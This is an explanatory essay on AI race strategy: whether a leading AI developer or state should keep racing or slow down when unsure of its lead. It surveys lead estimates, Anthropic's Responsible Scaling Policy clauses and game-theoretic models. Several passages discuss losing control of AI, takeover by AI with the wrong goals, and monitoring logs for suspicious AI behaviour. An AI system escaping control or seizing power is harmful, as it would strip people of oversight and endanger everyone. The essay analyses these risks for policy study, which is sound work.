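# Racing as a precaution: how an AI leader should decide when it is unsure of its lead

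## The choice a leader faces when it cannot see its rivals

Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and their governments increasingly treat the contest as a matter of national power. The developer or state that is ahead at any given time is the leader, and its nearest competitor is the rival. The lead is the time the rival would need, at its present pace, to reach the leader's current capability. Analysts usually give it in months.

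A leader can race by developing at full speed, or slow by delaying development to spend the time on safety, for instance testing a model for dangerous behaviour or building tools to monitor it. Racing raises the chance of a catastrophe, meaning a disaster from unsafe AI that harms everyone, whoever built the system. But if the leader slows for longer than its lead allows, the rival will overtake it.

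Both dangers were in the news in September 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believed no lab had made enough progress on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend) and monitoring to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Within days the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, voiced the opposite worry: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

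In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the national security specialist Connor Martin compared the position of the American companies to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by pressing on whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint restraint. No company wants to slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage. Uncertainty about the lead is a separate problem, because even a leader that is quite sure its rival will never slow down needs to know how far behind the rival is to tell how much it would lose by delaying.

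A leader considering a four-month delay can take it and still be first if its lead is nine months, but not if its lead is one month. For this choice, a lead is long if it exceeds the delay being considered and short if it does not. A lead is misjudged if it is shorter or longer than the leader believes, and misjudging it can cause two errors.

The first error is to slow down when the lead is short. The leader loses its place, and the risk of catastrophe remains because the rival now builds the most capable systems and may take less care. The second error is to race when the lead is long, which means running a risk that the leader had time to reduce. The leader may also never find out that this was a mistake. A company will notice if it loses first place, but if it races with a nine-month lead and comes to no harm, it will probably conclude that racing was right.

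Precautionary racing is a response to the first error. A leader may well think that its lead is long but race anyway, in case the lead is shorter than it looks. Racing adds to the risk of catastrophe, and the amount it adds may change during takeoff, the period in which AI speeds up AI research and capability grows much faster than before.

### Why public rankings do not settle the matter

A leader knows its own best model, but it sees mainly the models its rivals have released, and companies hold stronger models than they release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on a Thursday in early September 2026. By the following Tuesday, Axios reported, the company had disclosed that it already had a stronger, unreleased model and that this model had found a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. A competitor that compared itself with Astra during those five days would have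 underestimated OpenAI.

Published estimates of the lead have the same limit. Some of the most careful come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. (NIST now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.) CAISI runs a model through a set of benchmarks, or standard collections of test tasks, and combines the results into one score using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of the test-taker together. On its scale, 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. CAISI then finds an earlier American model that performed at about the same level and measures the gap as the time between the two release dates. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, a Chinese model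 released in June 2026 performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which is a gap of six months.

A gap between release dates equals the real lead only if both sides hold their models back for the same length of time. If the leader keeps a model internal for *a* months before release and the rival keeps its own for *b* months, then

real lead = public gap + *a* − *b*.

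Suppose the public gap is six months. If the leader holds its models back for three months before release and the rival holds its own back for one, the real lead is eight months. If the leader waits one month and the rival three, the real lead is four months. The leader knows its own delay, *a*, but not the rival's delay, *b*, which no public ranking shows.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model how this kind of concealment affects a race. Two firms each choose a speed of development between zero and full, while a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutional preparedness, rises at a constant slower rate. Once the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end both their profits. Under one possible strategy, the leading firm races to a chosen distance above the threshold,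 then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. A firm can follow this strategy only if it can see where its rival is, which it always can in the basic version of the model. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before deployment. Restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks it can build a larger lead before the other can respond, and a longer delay increases the temptation. This is a mathematical result about profit-maximising firms, not a measurement of how real ones behave. If anything, it understates the leader's difficulty, since the delay in the model has a fixed length and a real leader has to guess at it.

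The leader may not even know which competitor is its closest rival. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, points out that dozens of Chinese companies now build competitive models and that their releases tend to come as a surprise. DeepSeek, whose success in early 2025 knocked about a trillion dollars off US technology shares, grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered the field in June 2026 with a model trained entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of that month, the model was among the three most popular on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Popularity there reflects price as well as capability, so Meituan was not necessarily close to the frontier. But the lead is the distance to the best of all these competitors, and a leader that watches only the three or four best-known ones can miss its closest rival.

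### How large the leads look in late 2026

The lead among American companies changes hands often. Gul describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The research institute Epoch AI combines more than fifty benchmarks into a single score for each model. According to Globaia's chart of the data, the record score has passed from one lab to another 12 times since March 2023, or about once every three or four months. That interval is a rough upper limit on the typical public lead, because a lab that takes the record has by then matched everything the previous holder had released.

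Estimates of the gap between the United States and China vary much more. Using data up to about the beginning of 2026, Epoch AI found that every record-setting model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. That spring, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at skill in cyberattacks. It found that leading open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run, in this case two Chinese ones) performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). That gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI found a similar average lag in general capability for open-weight models, four months since January 2026, but that figure compares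 open models with closed ones, not China with the United States.

Other measures suggest that the gap is close to zero. Business Today (2026) reported in April that, according to Stanford University's AI Index, the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of about 3% in the autumn, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The two series are hard to reconcile, since Stanford put the gap below 3% when Bloomberg Intelligence still put it several times as wide. A leader also cannot convert a percentage gap in test scores into months without knowing how fast scores are rising.

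Sources also disagree on whether the gap between American and Chinese models is growing or shrinking. Bloomberg Intelligence saw it shrink through 2026. The Decoder reported that CAISI's spring results showed it widening, while DeepSeek presented the model CAISI tested as roughly level with current American ones.

The most recent estimates of the gap are no closer together. In October Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, told China Daily that it had narrowed to two or three months, about one generation of models. In late November *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put it at up to nine months and listed US export controls among the causes. China Daily is a state newspaper and CAISI is an arm of the US government, so neither is a disinterested source, but the choice of tests is a simpler explanation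 for most of the disagreement.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much the apparent lead can depend on the test. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, the Chinese model scored 91.4%, about the same as the 90.9% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote itself and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.8 60.7% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 78.0%. Strong models now get nearly everything right on many of the older public tests, so their scores can't differ much, and developers can tune a model to a test they have seen. The private test is probably the better guide to the lead, though it covers only one kind of work.

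Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026, split the evaluators in the same way. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best public models of Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of web-programming tests, and that its release had upset a comfortable assumption in Washington that China was six to 12 months behind. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that, on 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, Kimi K3 outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the release, found that in a simulated attack on a company network Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts at building a working software exploit, it never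 achieved full control of the target, while the strongest models did so 20 times on average. A government that fears cyberattacks and a company that sells programming tools could therefore both be right in drawing opposite conclusions about the lead from this one model.

By most of these estimates, the American lead over China is long compared with a one-month delay. A six-month delay would fit within CAISI's estimate of eight months but not Zhang's of two or three. An American company has less evidence about its own lead, because its nearest rival is probably another American company with unreleased models.

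### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a catastrophe causes a loss of 100 arbitrary units and being overtaken causes a loss of 20. If the leader races, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, regardless of its lead. If it slows down and its lead is long, safety work reduces that chance to 5%. If it slows down and its lead is short, its rival is certain to overtake it and then has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe.

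The expected loss of a choice is its average loss, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Racing has an expected loss of 20% of 100, or 20, whether the lead is long or short. Slowing with a long lead has an expected loss of 5% of 100, or 5. Slowing with a short lead has an expected loss of 20 for being overtaken plus 25% of 100, or 45 in total.

| Expected loss | The lead is long | The lead is short |
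|---|---|---|
| **The leader races** | 20 | 20 |
| **The leader slows** | 5 | 45 |

Neither racing nor slowing is better in both columns of the table, so the right choice depends on the length of the lead, which the leader does not know. A leader that races with a long lead loses 15 more than if it had slowed, and one that slows with a short lead loses 25 more than if it had raced. The second error is worse here, but the choice also depends on how likely a short lead is and on whether the leader goes by averages or guards against the worst case.

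The numbers in the table are illustrative, and the people in the dispute would choose very different ones. Bessent said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", which implies a loss from being overtaken far above 20. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Someone who shares that fear may think a catastrophe much more than five times as bad as second place. The example also assumes that a leader racing at full speed keeps its place even when its lead is short, which is true only if the rival is not faster. It further assumes that a rival in front would be slightly more dangerous than a racing leader. If the rival were instead as careful as a leader that slows, with a 5% chance of catastrophe, the expected loss from slowing with a short lead would be 25 instead of 45, and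 the case for racing as a precaution would be much weaker.

A leader that is unsure of its lead has three main options. The first is to race until it is certain it is ahead, because slowing down in the mistaken belief that it leads would give up first place and leave a rival in control of the danger. The second is to slow down anyway and accept the risk of being overtaken, because a catastrophe would be worse than second place. The third is to slow down only partly, giving up no more of the lead than it can safely count on, or to slow down only together with its rivals.

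## The case for racing until a lead is certain

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the clearest written rule of this kind. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Since February 2026, the company's promise to slow down has depended on evidence about its competitors. Anthropic made this change because it expects that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do safety research or work for the public benefit. The company says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, has defended it at length, speaking for himself.

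The risk to the world depends on every developer. If the leader pauses for six months and its rival is three months behind, the dangerous capability arrives three months later than it would have, and the rival develops it first. Karnofsky thinks several companies close to the frontier would treat a pause by the leader as an opportunity rather than a warning, so he rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. But players in a prisoner's dilemma are also expected to exploit a rival's restraint, so he probably means that these companies would not show restraint in return, whatever the leader did.

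In the worked example above, a leader that slows with a short lead loses 25 units, but only five of those come from the rival being more dangerous. The other 20 come from losing first place itself, so the argument also needs a reason to count that loss so heavily.

Those who favor racing until a lead is certain argue that it gives a company influence. A company needs highly capable models to study how such models go wrong, and it needs standing in the industry to change what others do. Karnofsky observes that lawmakers find it much easier to require practices that developers already follow, so a company at the frontier can set standards by example. He also thinks that the leader in a race can most credibly propose a draw. He expects that a company that paused alone in the present political climate would look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit. These are strong reasons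 not to drop out of the race, but weaker reasons not to slip to second place, because a company whose best model is a few months behind can still do most of the same research.

The last step in the argument is that a leader that races today can still slow down next month, but if it loses its place, it may never get it back. The record so far does not support the second half of that claim, at least among American companies, where first place changes hands every few months. The claim depends on takeoff being different, with a small lead growing until nobody can close it. Anthropic seems to expect something like this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reviewed the prospectus the company filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. By his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

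But the option of slowing later is useful only to a leader that can tell when to use it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in the same prospectus that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. A week later, the company amended the text to say that this had already happened. A catastrophe may also be irreversible, so the possibility that a lost lead might never be regained does not by itself justify racing.

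### From a promise to pause to a promise with conditions

The first version of Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, described a series of capability levels and the protections that a model at each level would need. The company committed to pause training and deployment if it reached a level before the protections were ready. Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in the commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that this commitment always had an exception, although people usually remember it as unconditional. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, published in October 2024, widened it considerably. Anthropic could now lower its own protections if another developer had passed one of the thresholds, or was about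 to, without equivalent protections. In return, it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

Few readers paid much attention to the exception. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic let people believe the pause was binding, and Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression.

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, moved the condition from a footnote to the centre of the policy. Anthropic now separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. The first group contains its existing protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, a public roadmap of safety goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months. The second contains the more demanding standards, including several that Anthropic had previously presented as its own obligations. Anthropic writes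 of this second group that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Williams and Freund describe the effect as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong protections and allow itself to weaken them if competitors did not match them. It now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. As a result, a leader that can learn nothing about its rivals, and so does not know how far ahead it is, may carry on under the 2026 rule, whereas the 2023 rule required it to pause.

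The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December, lists nothing newer. The commitment that applies when Anthropic is in the lead is worded the same in versions 3.0 and 3.4, but the company has changed two things around it.

In April, Anthropic added a statement that its commitments do not stop it from holding back in other circumstances, and that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where no commitment applies. Anthropic described this as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. The statement may matter a great deal to a management that wants to pause, but it does not oblige any management to do so.

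The company also rewrote the threshold at which the commitment begins to apply. In version 3.0, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.4 can be met in either of two ways. Either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or the company must "observe or expect" two years' progress in one, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. For example, if the combined effect of more computing power and better algorithms normally grows ninefold in a year, the doubled rate is 81-fold. The acceleration must also look likely to reinforce itself, so the threshold is not met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes.

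### The leader's clause, phrase by phrase

The promise to delay is in an appendix on competitors. It applies if Anthropic has developed "or will imminently develop" a highly capable model, meaning one that crosses the threshold just described. The clause does not require the company to delay below that threshold, however long its lead.

Anthropic must then have "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". This test is demanding because the evidence has to cover every competitor, including ones the company is not watching, and their unreleased models. It also has to cover what competitors will do next, which a comparison of today's models cannot show. Anthropic does not define "clear" as a probability or "soon" as a number of months. It concedes in the appendix that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether the clause applies, and will have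 to use its best judgement.

If both conditions hold, Anthropic will require "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained". To meet this standard, a developer should be able to show that nobody, even a team backed by a major state, could do much more harm by using the model or stealing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which are all a thief needs to run it). It should be able to show the same for its own staff, including the chief executive. It should also have good grounds to think the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own.

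Until it has such an argument, Anthropic will "delay AI development and deployment as needed". This promise to pause covers training as well as release and has no maximum length.

The delay can also end early, because it lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The company needs clear evidence to start a delay but can end one just by changing its belief. A surprise like the release of Kimi K3, which divided the evaluators, could end a delay before anyone knew which evaluators were right.

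The appendix has two more commitments. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at or near the threshold can show that the risk is contained, it will match them, delaying if it has to. If a single competitor adopts a markedly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay. The promises about delay therefore depend on what Anthropic can establish about its rivals.

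| What Anthropic can establish once it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model | What it promises about delay |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can show that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can show that the risk is contained | Delay as needed to match them |
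| A competitor is close and less careful | No promise |
| Too little to tell | No promise; the company uses its judgement |

The last row describes the leader this inquiry began with. The clause guards such a leader well against slowing down when its lead is short, but it also means the leader will sometimes race when its lead is long. This would probably happen often, since it is hard to see how Anthropic could get clear evidence about its nearest American competitors unless they gave it access.

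The problem gets worse if other companies copy the rule, as Karnofsky hopes they will copy the policy in general. Suppose two companies have adopted the clause and one is five months ahead, but neither can prove which. The clause then requires neither to delay, although the leader could have delayed four months and still been ahead.

### Who judges the lead

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that version 3.0 of the policy has Anthropic promise a strong argument and also decide whether the argument is strong. He would not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI with the same discretion, whatever one thinks of Anthropic. He also notes that the appendix leaves out the situation he considers most likely, in which Anthropic has no significant lead over a strong competitor with worse protections. He presumes that Anthropic would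 then go ahead if it thought itself sufficiently better than that competitor.

Mowshowitz also worries that the new policy no longer requires Anthropic to stay practically able to pause. If he is right, this weakens the argument for racing, which relies on the leader being able to slow down later. A company that hasn't prepared to stop may find that it can't.

Anthropic does have some internal checks. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether to proceed. If their case relies heavily on the claim that competitors pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within the company, must also approve it. The Risk Report must then set out what Anthropic knows about its competitors' models and protections and how the comparison affected the decision. At least 200 employees see the full text. If Anthropic significantly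 redacts a report on highly capable models, an outside reviewer must examine it. These rules would make it awkward for Anthropic to claim falsely that a rival is close behind, but they do not let anyone outside the company overrule its view of its lead. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework" for the time being.

Their other main complaint is that the burden of proof now falls on those who argue for caution. They think this makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models whose risks are unacceptable. A real pause would have been a large sacrifice for the company, so it would have shown outsiders that the danger was serious and might have prompted governments to act. Admitting to high risk in a report and then justifying deployment will not have the same effect. Eleven other companies have adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic published its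 first, and the critics fear that some may now weaken theirs without adding the new reports. They also argue that if the problem is that acting alone would set any company back too far, Anthropic ought to be pressing harder for regulation than it is.

Even so, Williams and Freund came to like the new policy more. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than maintain a promise it would not honour.

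Karnofsky argues, on the burden of proof, that the old rule distorted the evidence. If Anthropic had found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to stop or slow down, which would have been enormously damaging, so there was great pressure to find that the model had not. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls, but he says he felt the pressure. He thinks Anthropic is more likely to be candid in a Risk Report that carries no automatic penalty.

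He also doubts that a pause would work as an alarm. A developer loses the ability to show that a model is safe well before it can convince others that the model is dangerous. Anthropic switched on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that its models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. More than nine months later, after extensive work that included a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped at the first serious doubt would have had little to show a sceptical government. This is a good reason to expect less from a lone pause than its advocates do, but it is not evidence that the danger was small. A pause also buys time for safety work whether or not anyone else finds it persuasive.

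Karnofsky concedes most of what the critics say about judging leads, but draws the opposite conclusion. He agrees that a company can hardly know what protections its competitors have or what their internal models can do. For him, this means that a promise to pause unless there was positive proof about competitors could commit Anthropic to a large sacrifice that nobody thought was a good idea. He sees the commitments on competitors mainly as a signal of intentions and expects them to do little good or harm. He also does not believe that any frontier company will slow down significantly because of a policy like this one. He can imagine circumstances in which a company would be right to pause alone, but has little confidence that anyone could write them down in advance.

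This is a frank defence, and it makes the clause less valuable as a safeguard. If the person who led the drafting expects so little of it, the rule in practice is to keep racing unless management decides otherwise. Much then depends on whether Anthropic is more careful than the companies it is trying to stay ahead of, and racing can reduce that difference. How careful a developer is depends largely on what it does, and one that moves as fast as its least careful rival has less time for testing. In the worked example, a leader whose risk rose from 20% to 25% as it tried to keep up would be as dangerous as the rival it was keeping out of first place.

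### The threshold decision of November 2026

The leader's clause came closer to a practical test on 10 November 2026. Zinner reports that Anthropic announced that day, in a second amendment to its prospectus, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy lets the company act on what it expects.

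Whether the clause now applies depends first on whether Anthropic is about to have a highly capable model. The decision suggests it is, since it rests on models still to come. But the company did not say which models it meant, how much acceleration it expects from them or when, so outsiders cannot tell whether "imminently" fits. The timing was uncertain even in retrospect. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had seen the unredacted figures, thought it plausible that Anthropic had passed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking it had not.

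The clause also requires clear evidence about competitors, and on this point the case for applying it looks weak. Anthropic's statements to investors do not suggest that it is sure of a long lead. On Mowshowitz's reading of the October prospectus, it expects to lose to its rivals unless AI speeds up its research, and it will not slow frontier development on its own. It is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. In November it said that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would report further. The clause therefore probably does not oblige Anthropic to delay anything now.

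Meeting the threshold brings other duties. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and an internal team that finds more ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. These measures could make racing safer, but they don't require the company to slow down.

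Secrecy also encourages racing. Anthropic had METR leave its forecasts for future models out of a public assessment, on the grounds that such confidential information could speed up other developers. This is sensible in a race. But competitors then know that Anthropic expects to accelerate without knowing by how much, and a competitor that races as a precaution will take that as a reason to go faster.

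### The same argument between states

Treasury Secretary Bessent applies the argument to countries when he says that America cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Anthropic holds a milder version. One goal in its safety roadmap, which Mowshowitz quotes, is a plan for policymakers that would make the whole industry safe without "slowing the AI development of democracies relative to that of autocracies". This would allow both sides to slow down together, and arguably a delay that still leaves the democracies ahead. Bessent's version allows less, because he bases his conclusion on what China will do and not on how far behind it is. Given clear evidence of a nine-month lead, a government that followed Anthropic's clause would have to delay, while one that followed Bessent's remark still would not.

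A state has less need to race than a company does in one respect, because it can order all the developers on its territory to slow down together. If the United States did this, its remaining competition would be with China, and by most estimates the American lead over China is longer than the typical lead of one American company over another.

Being overtaken may well harm a state more than a company. A company that falls to second place still has customers and can try again with its next model, but a government that fears for its military position may not expect a second chance. It may even consider being overtaken worse than a catastrophe. In that case, with the other numbers in the worked example unchanged, racing would be the better choice even if a short lead were quite unlikely.

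That reasoning assumes that a country keeps what it gains by racing, but its models could be stolen. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect models that cross the automated-research threshold with security roughly equal to level 4 on a scale devised by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Williams and Freund describe this level as protection against the theft of model weights by state-level adversaries, and note that Anthropic no longer commits to reaching it on its own. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to secure models against state-backed attackers within about two years, short of pausing development or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be much the same. If he is right, a country that races at full speed will build models it cannot protect, and a rival could close a gap of many months by stealing one. Even a government that cared only about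 staying ahead would then have a reason to give up part of its lead to improve security.

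## The case for slowing even at the risk of being overtaken

A leader can lose what it gained by racing, either to theft or by building a system it cannot control. The second risk is the main reason to slow down even when the lead may be short. Racing makes losing control more likely, and a developer that loses control gains little from being first, because it suffers the catastrophe along with everyone else. A company or country can often recover from losing first place, but it may not recover from a catastrophe.

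### Whether first place is decisive

Many people who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this and argue that it makes racing self-defeating. A system able to overwhelm the armed forces of the great powers could also overwhelm the state that built it. Its capabilities would also have to rise very fast, or other countries could keep pace, and a fast rise would leave little time to learn how to control it.

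The same assumption gives rivals a reason to attack. If China believed that an American system would soon cancel out its nuclear deterrent, it might strike data centres and chip factories before that happened. It would have less reason to do so if it could steal the models and keep up, but then the United States would have gained little by racing. China might also hold back if it thought it could still win, but that would mean a close race with no time to spare for safety. If Katzke and Futerman are right, a long lead that a rival can see is dangerous in itself. They add that even a superintelligence under full control would give its operators enormous power over their own country, which weakens the claim that America must win to protect democracy.

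The case for racing depends on first place being decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that it would be. A leader with very advanced AI might dominate a country that had only today's systems, but not one whose AI was slightly behind. It might have to reach, say, level 30 in capability while its rivals were still at level 15. Such a gap is hard to open, since rivals can train their models on the leader's outputs, steal its weights or sabotage its data centres.

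The two papers cover opposite cases. If first place is decisive, racing for it risks war and loss of control, and if it is not, a country can survive being overtaken. They are less convincing about the cases in between, where first place is not valuable enough to provoke an attack but losing it would still do lasting harm.

Katzke and Futerman think that America and China face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. Each prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only for fear that the other will. In their illustration, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. If mutual restraint were worth 3 points instead of 10, the threshold would rise to one in two.

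They also give an example in which racing is the better choice. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. If Chinese domination is as bad as human extinction, the United States will build it. If domination is only half as bad, and China is sure to keep control of its system, the two options are equally bad. The physicist Arthur Compton took a much stronger position on the possibility that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk.

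### How racing adds to the danger

If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more dangerous one arrives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much safety research also assumes that developers can stop. For example, testing whether a model is dangerous is of little use if the company will go ahead anyway.

Solving alignment would not be enough either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five kinds of catastrophe, and only one, a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, is mainly a problem of alignment. The others are misuse by whoever controls the system, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Preventing these takes laws, treaties and institutions, which need time and public debate. This partly answers the argument that a developer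 must stay at the frontier to do useful safety research, because more capable models may help with alignment but do much less to speed up a treaty.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that racing exposes a country to being overtaken, to war, and to losing control of AI. The first danger is usually the reason given for racing, but the country that starts a race may lose it. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to try. Racing as a precaution would then create the close rival it was meant to guard against.

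They are more doubtful than Katzke and Futerman that a state would start a preventive war, because policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. They worry more about miscalculation. Nobody can count AI systems as they can count planes or missiles, so each side may believe it is ahead. Military AI would also leave leaders less time to think in a crisis.

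On the loss of control, they respond to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that America should build a "healthy lead" and then use part of it to work on safety. They object that this assumes China would not attack in the meantime and that Washington would use its lead for safety. They say the Trump administration has shown little interest in safety. This is a serious objection to any plan to race now and slow later, though it concerns one government rather than the idea itself.

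The evidence about China is too weak to support the argument. A country with a secret programme would look much the same in public as one with no programme. Even if Beijing is not racing, American companies are competing hard with each other.

### A model of when a state should pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how bad a catastrophe would have to be before a selfish state chose to pause. In the model, two states each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and then one of them builds it first.

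A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. The loser shares fully in the benefits if *W* = 0 and is completely subordinated to the winner if *W* = 1. If the winner loses control of its system, both states suffer a harm *C*, which can be much larger than 1.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control and that one that paused has no chance of it. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. The median forecast for human extinction is often about 5%, but in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes about as bad as extinction.

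A state's chance of winning depends on the capability gap between it and its rival and on σ, the uncertainty about how much capability superintelligence requires. When σ is small, even a slight advantage nearly guarantees a win. Two equal states each have a 50% chance if they make the same choice, but with σ at 0.1, a state that pauses while an equal rival races has an 18% chance.

Write *r* for the risk from racing and *L* for a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. If the rival pauses, a state does better by pausing too when

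*C* > (*W* / *r*) × (1 − e^(−*r*/σ)) × *L* − 1.

If the rival races, pausing is still better when

*C* > ((1 − *r*) × *W* / *r*) × (e^(*r*/σ) − 1) × *L* − 1.

The table shows the results of these formulas for two equal states with *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 and a 15% risk, and then the results when one assumption changes.

| Assumptions | Pausing is better if the rival pauses | Pausing is better if the rival races |
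|---|---|---|
| Starting values | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| The loser keeps 30% of the benefit (*W* = 0.7) | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |
| Twice the uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| Twice the risk from racing (30%) | *C* above 0.6 | *C* above 21.3 |
| The state is well ahead (88% chance of winning) | Any *C* | *C* above 1.4 |

A joint moratorium is therefore much easier to justify than a pause by one state. But it must also suit the state that is behind, which is harder to persuade. When the leader has an 88% chance of winning, the other state prefers a joint pause only if *C* is above 3.6.

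In the fourth row, doubling the danger of racing oddly makes a lone pause less attractive. This is because the model uses one number for both the risk a state takes and the speed it gains, so a more reckless rival is also much faster. If extra recklessness added less speed, the case for pausing alone would be stronger.

The worked example assigned a loss of 20 to being overtaken and 100 to a catastrophe, which corresponds to a *C* of 4. At that value, a state level with its rival should pause only if the rival does, while one that is well ahead should pause either way. Roussel and colleagues do not model a state that is unsure which position it is in, but they conjecture that this uncertainty would favour a moratorium. Their formulas support this in a simple case. A state that thinks it equally likely to be level with or well ahead of a racing rival does better on average by pausing if *C*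 is above about 3.1. At a *C* of 4, it gains nearly twice as much by pausing when it is well ahead as it loses by pausing when it is level.

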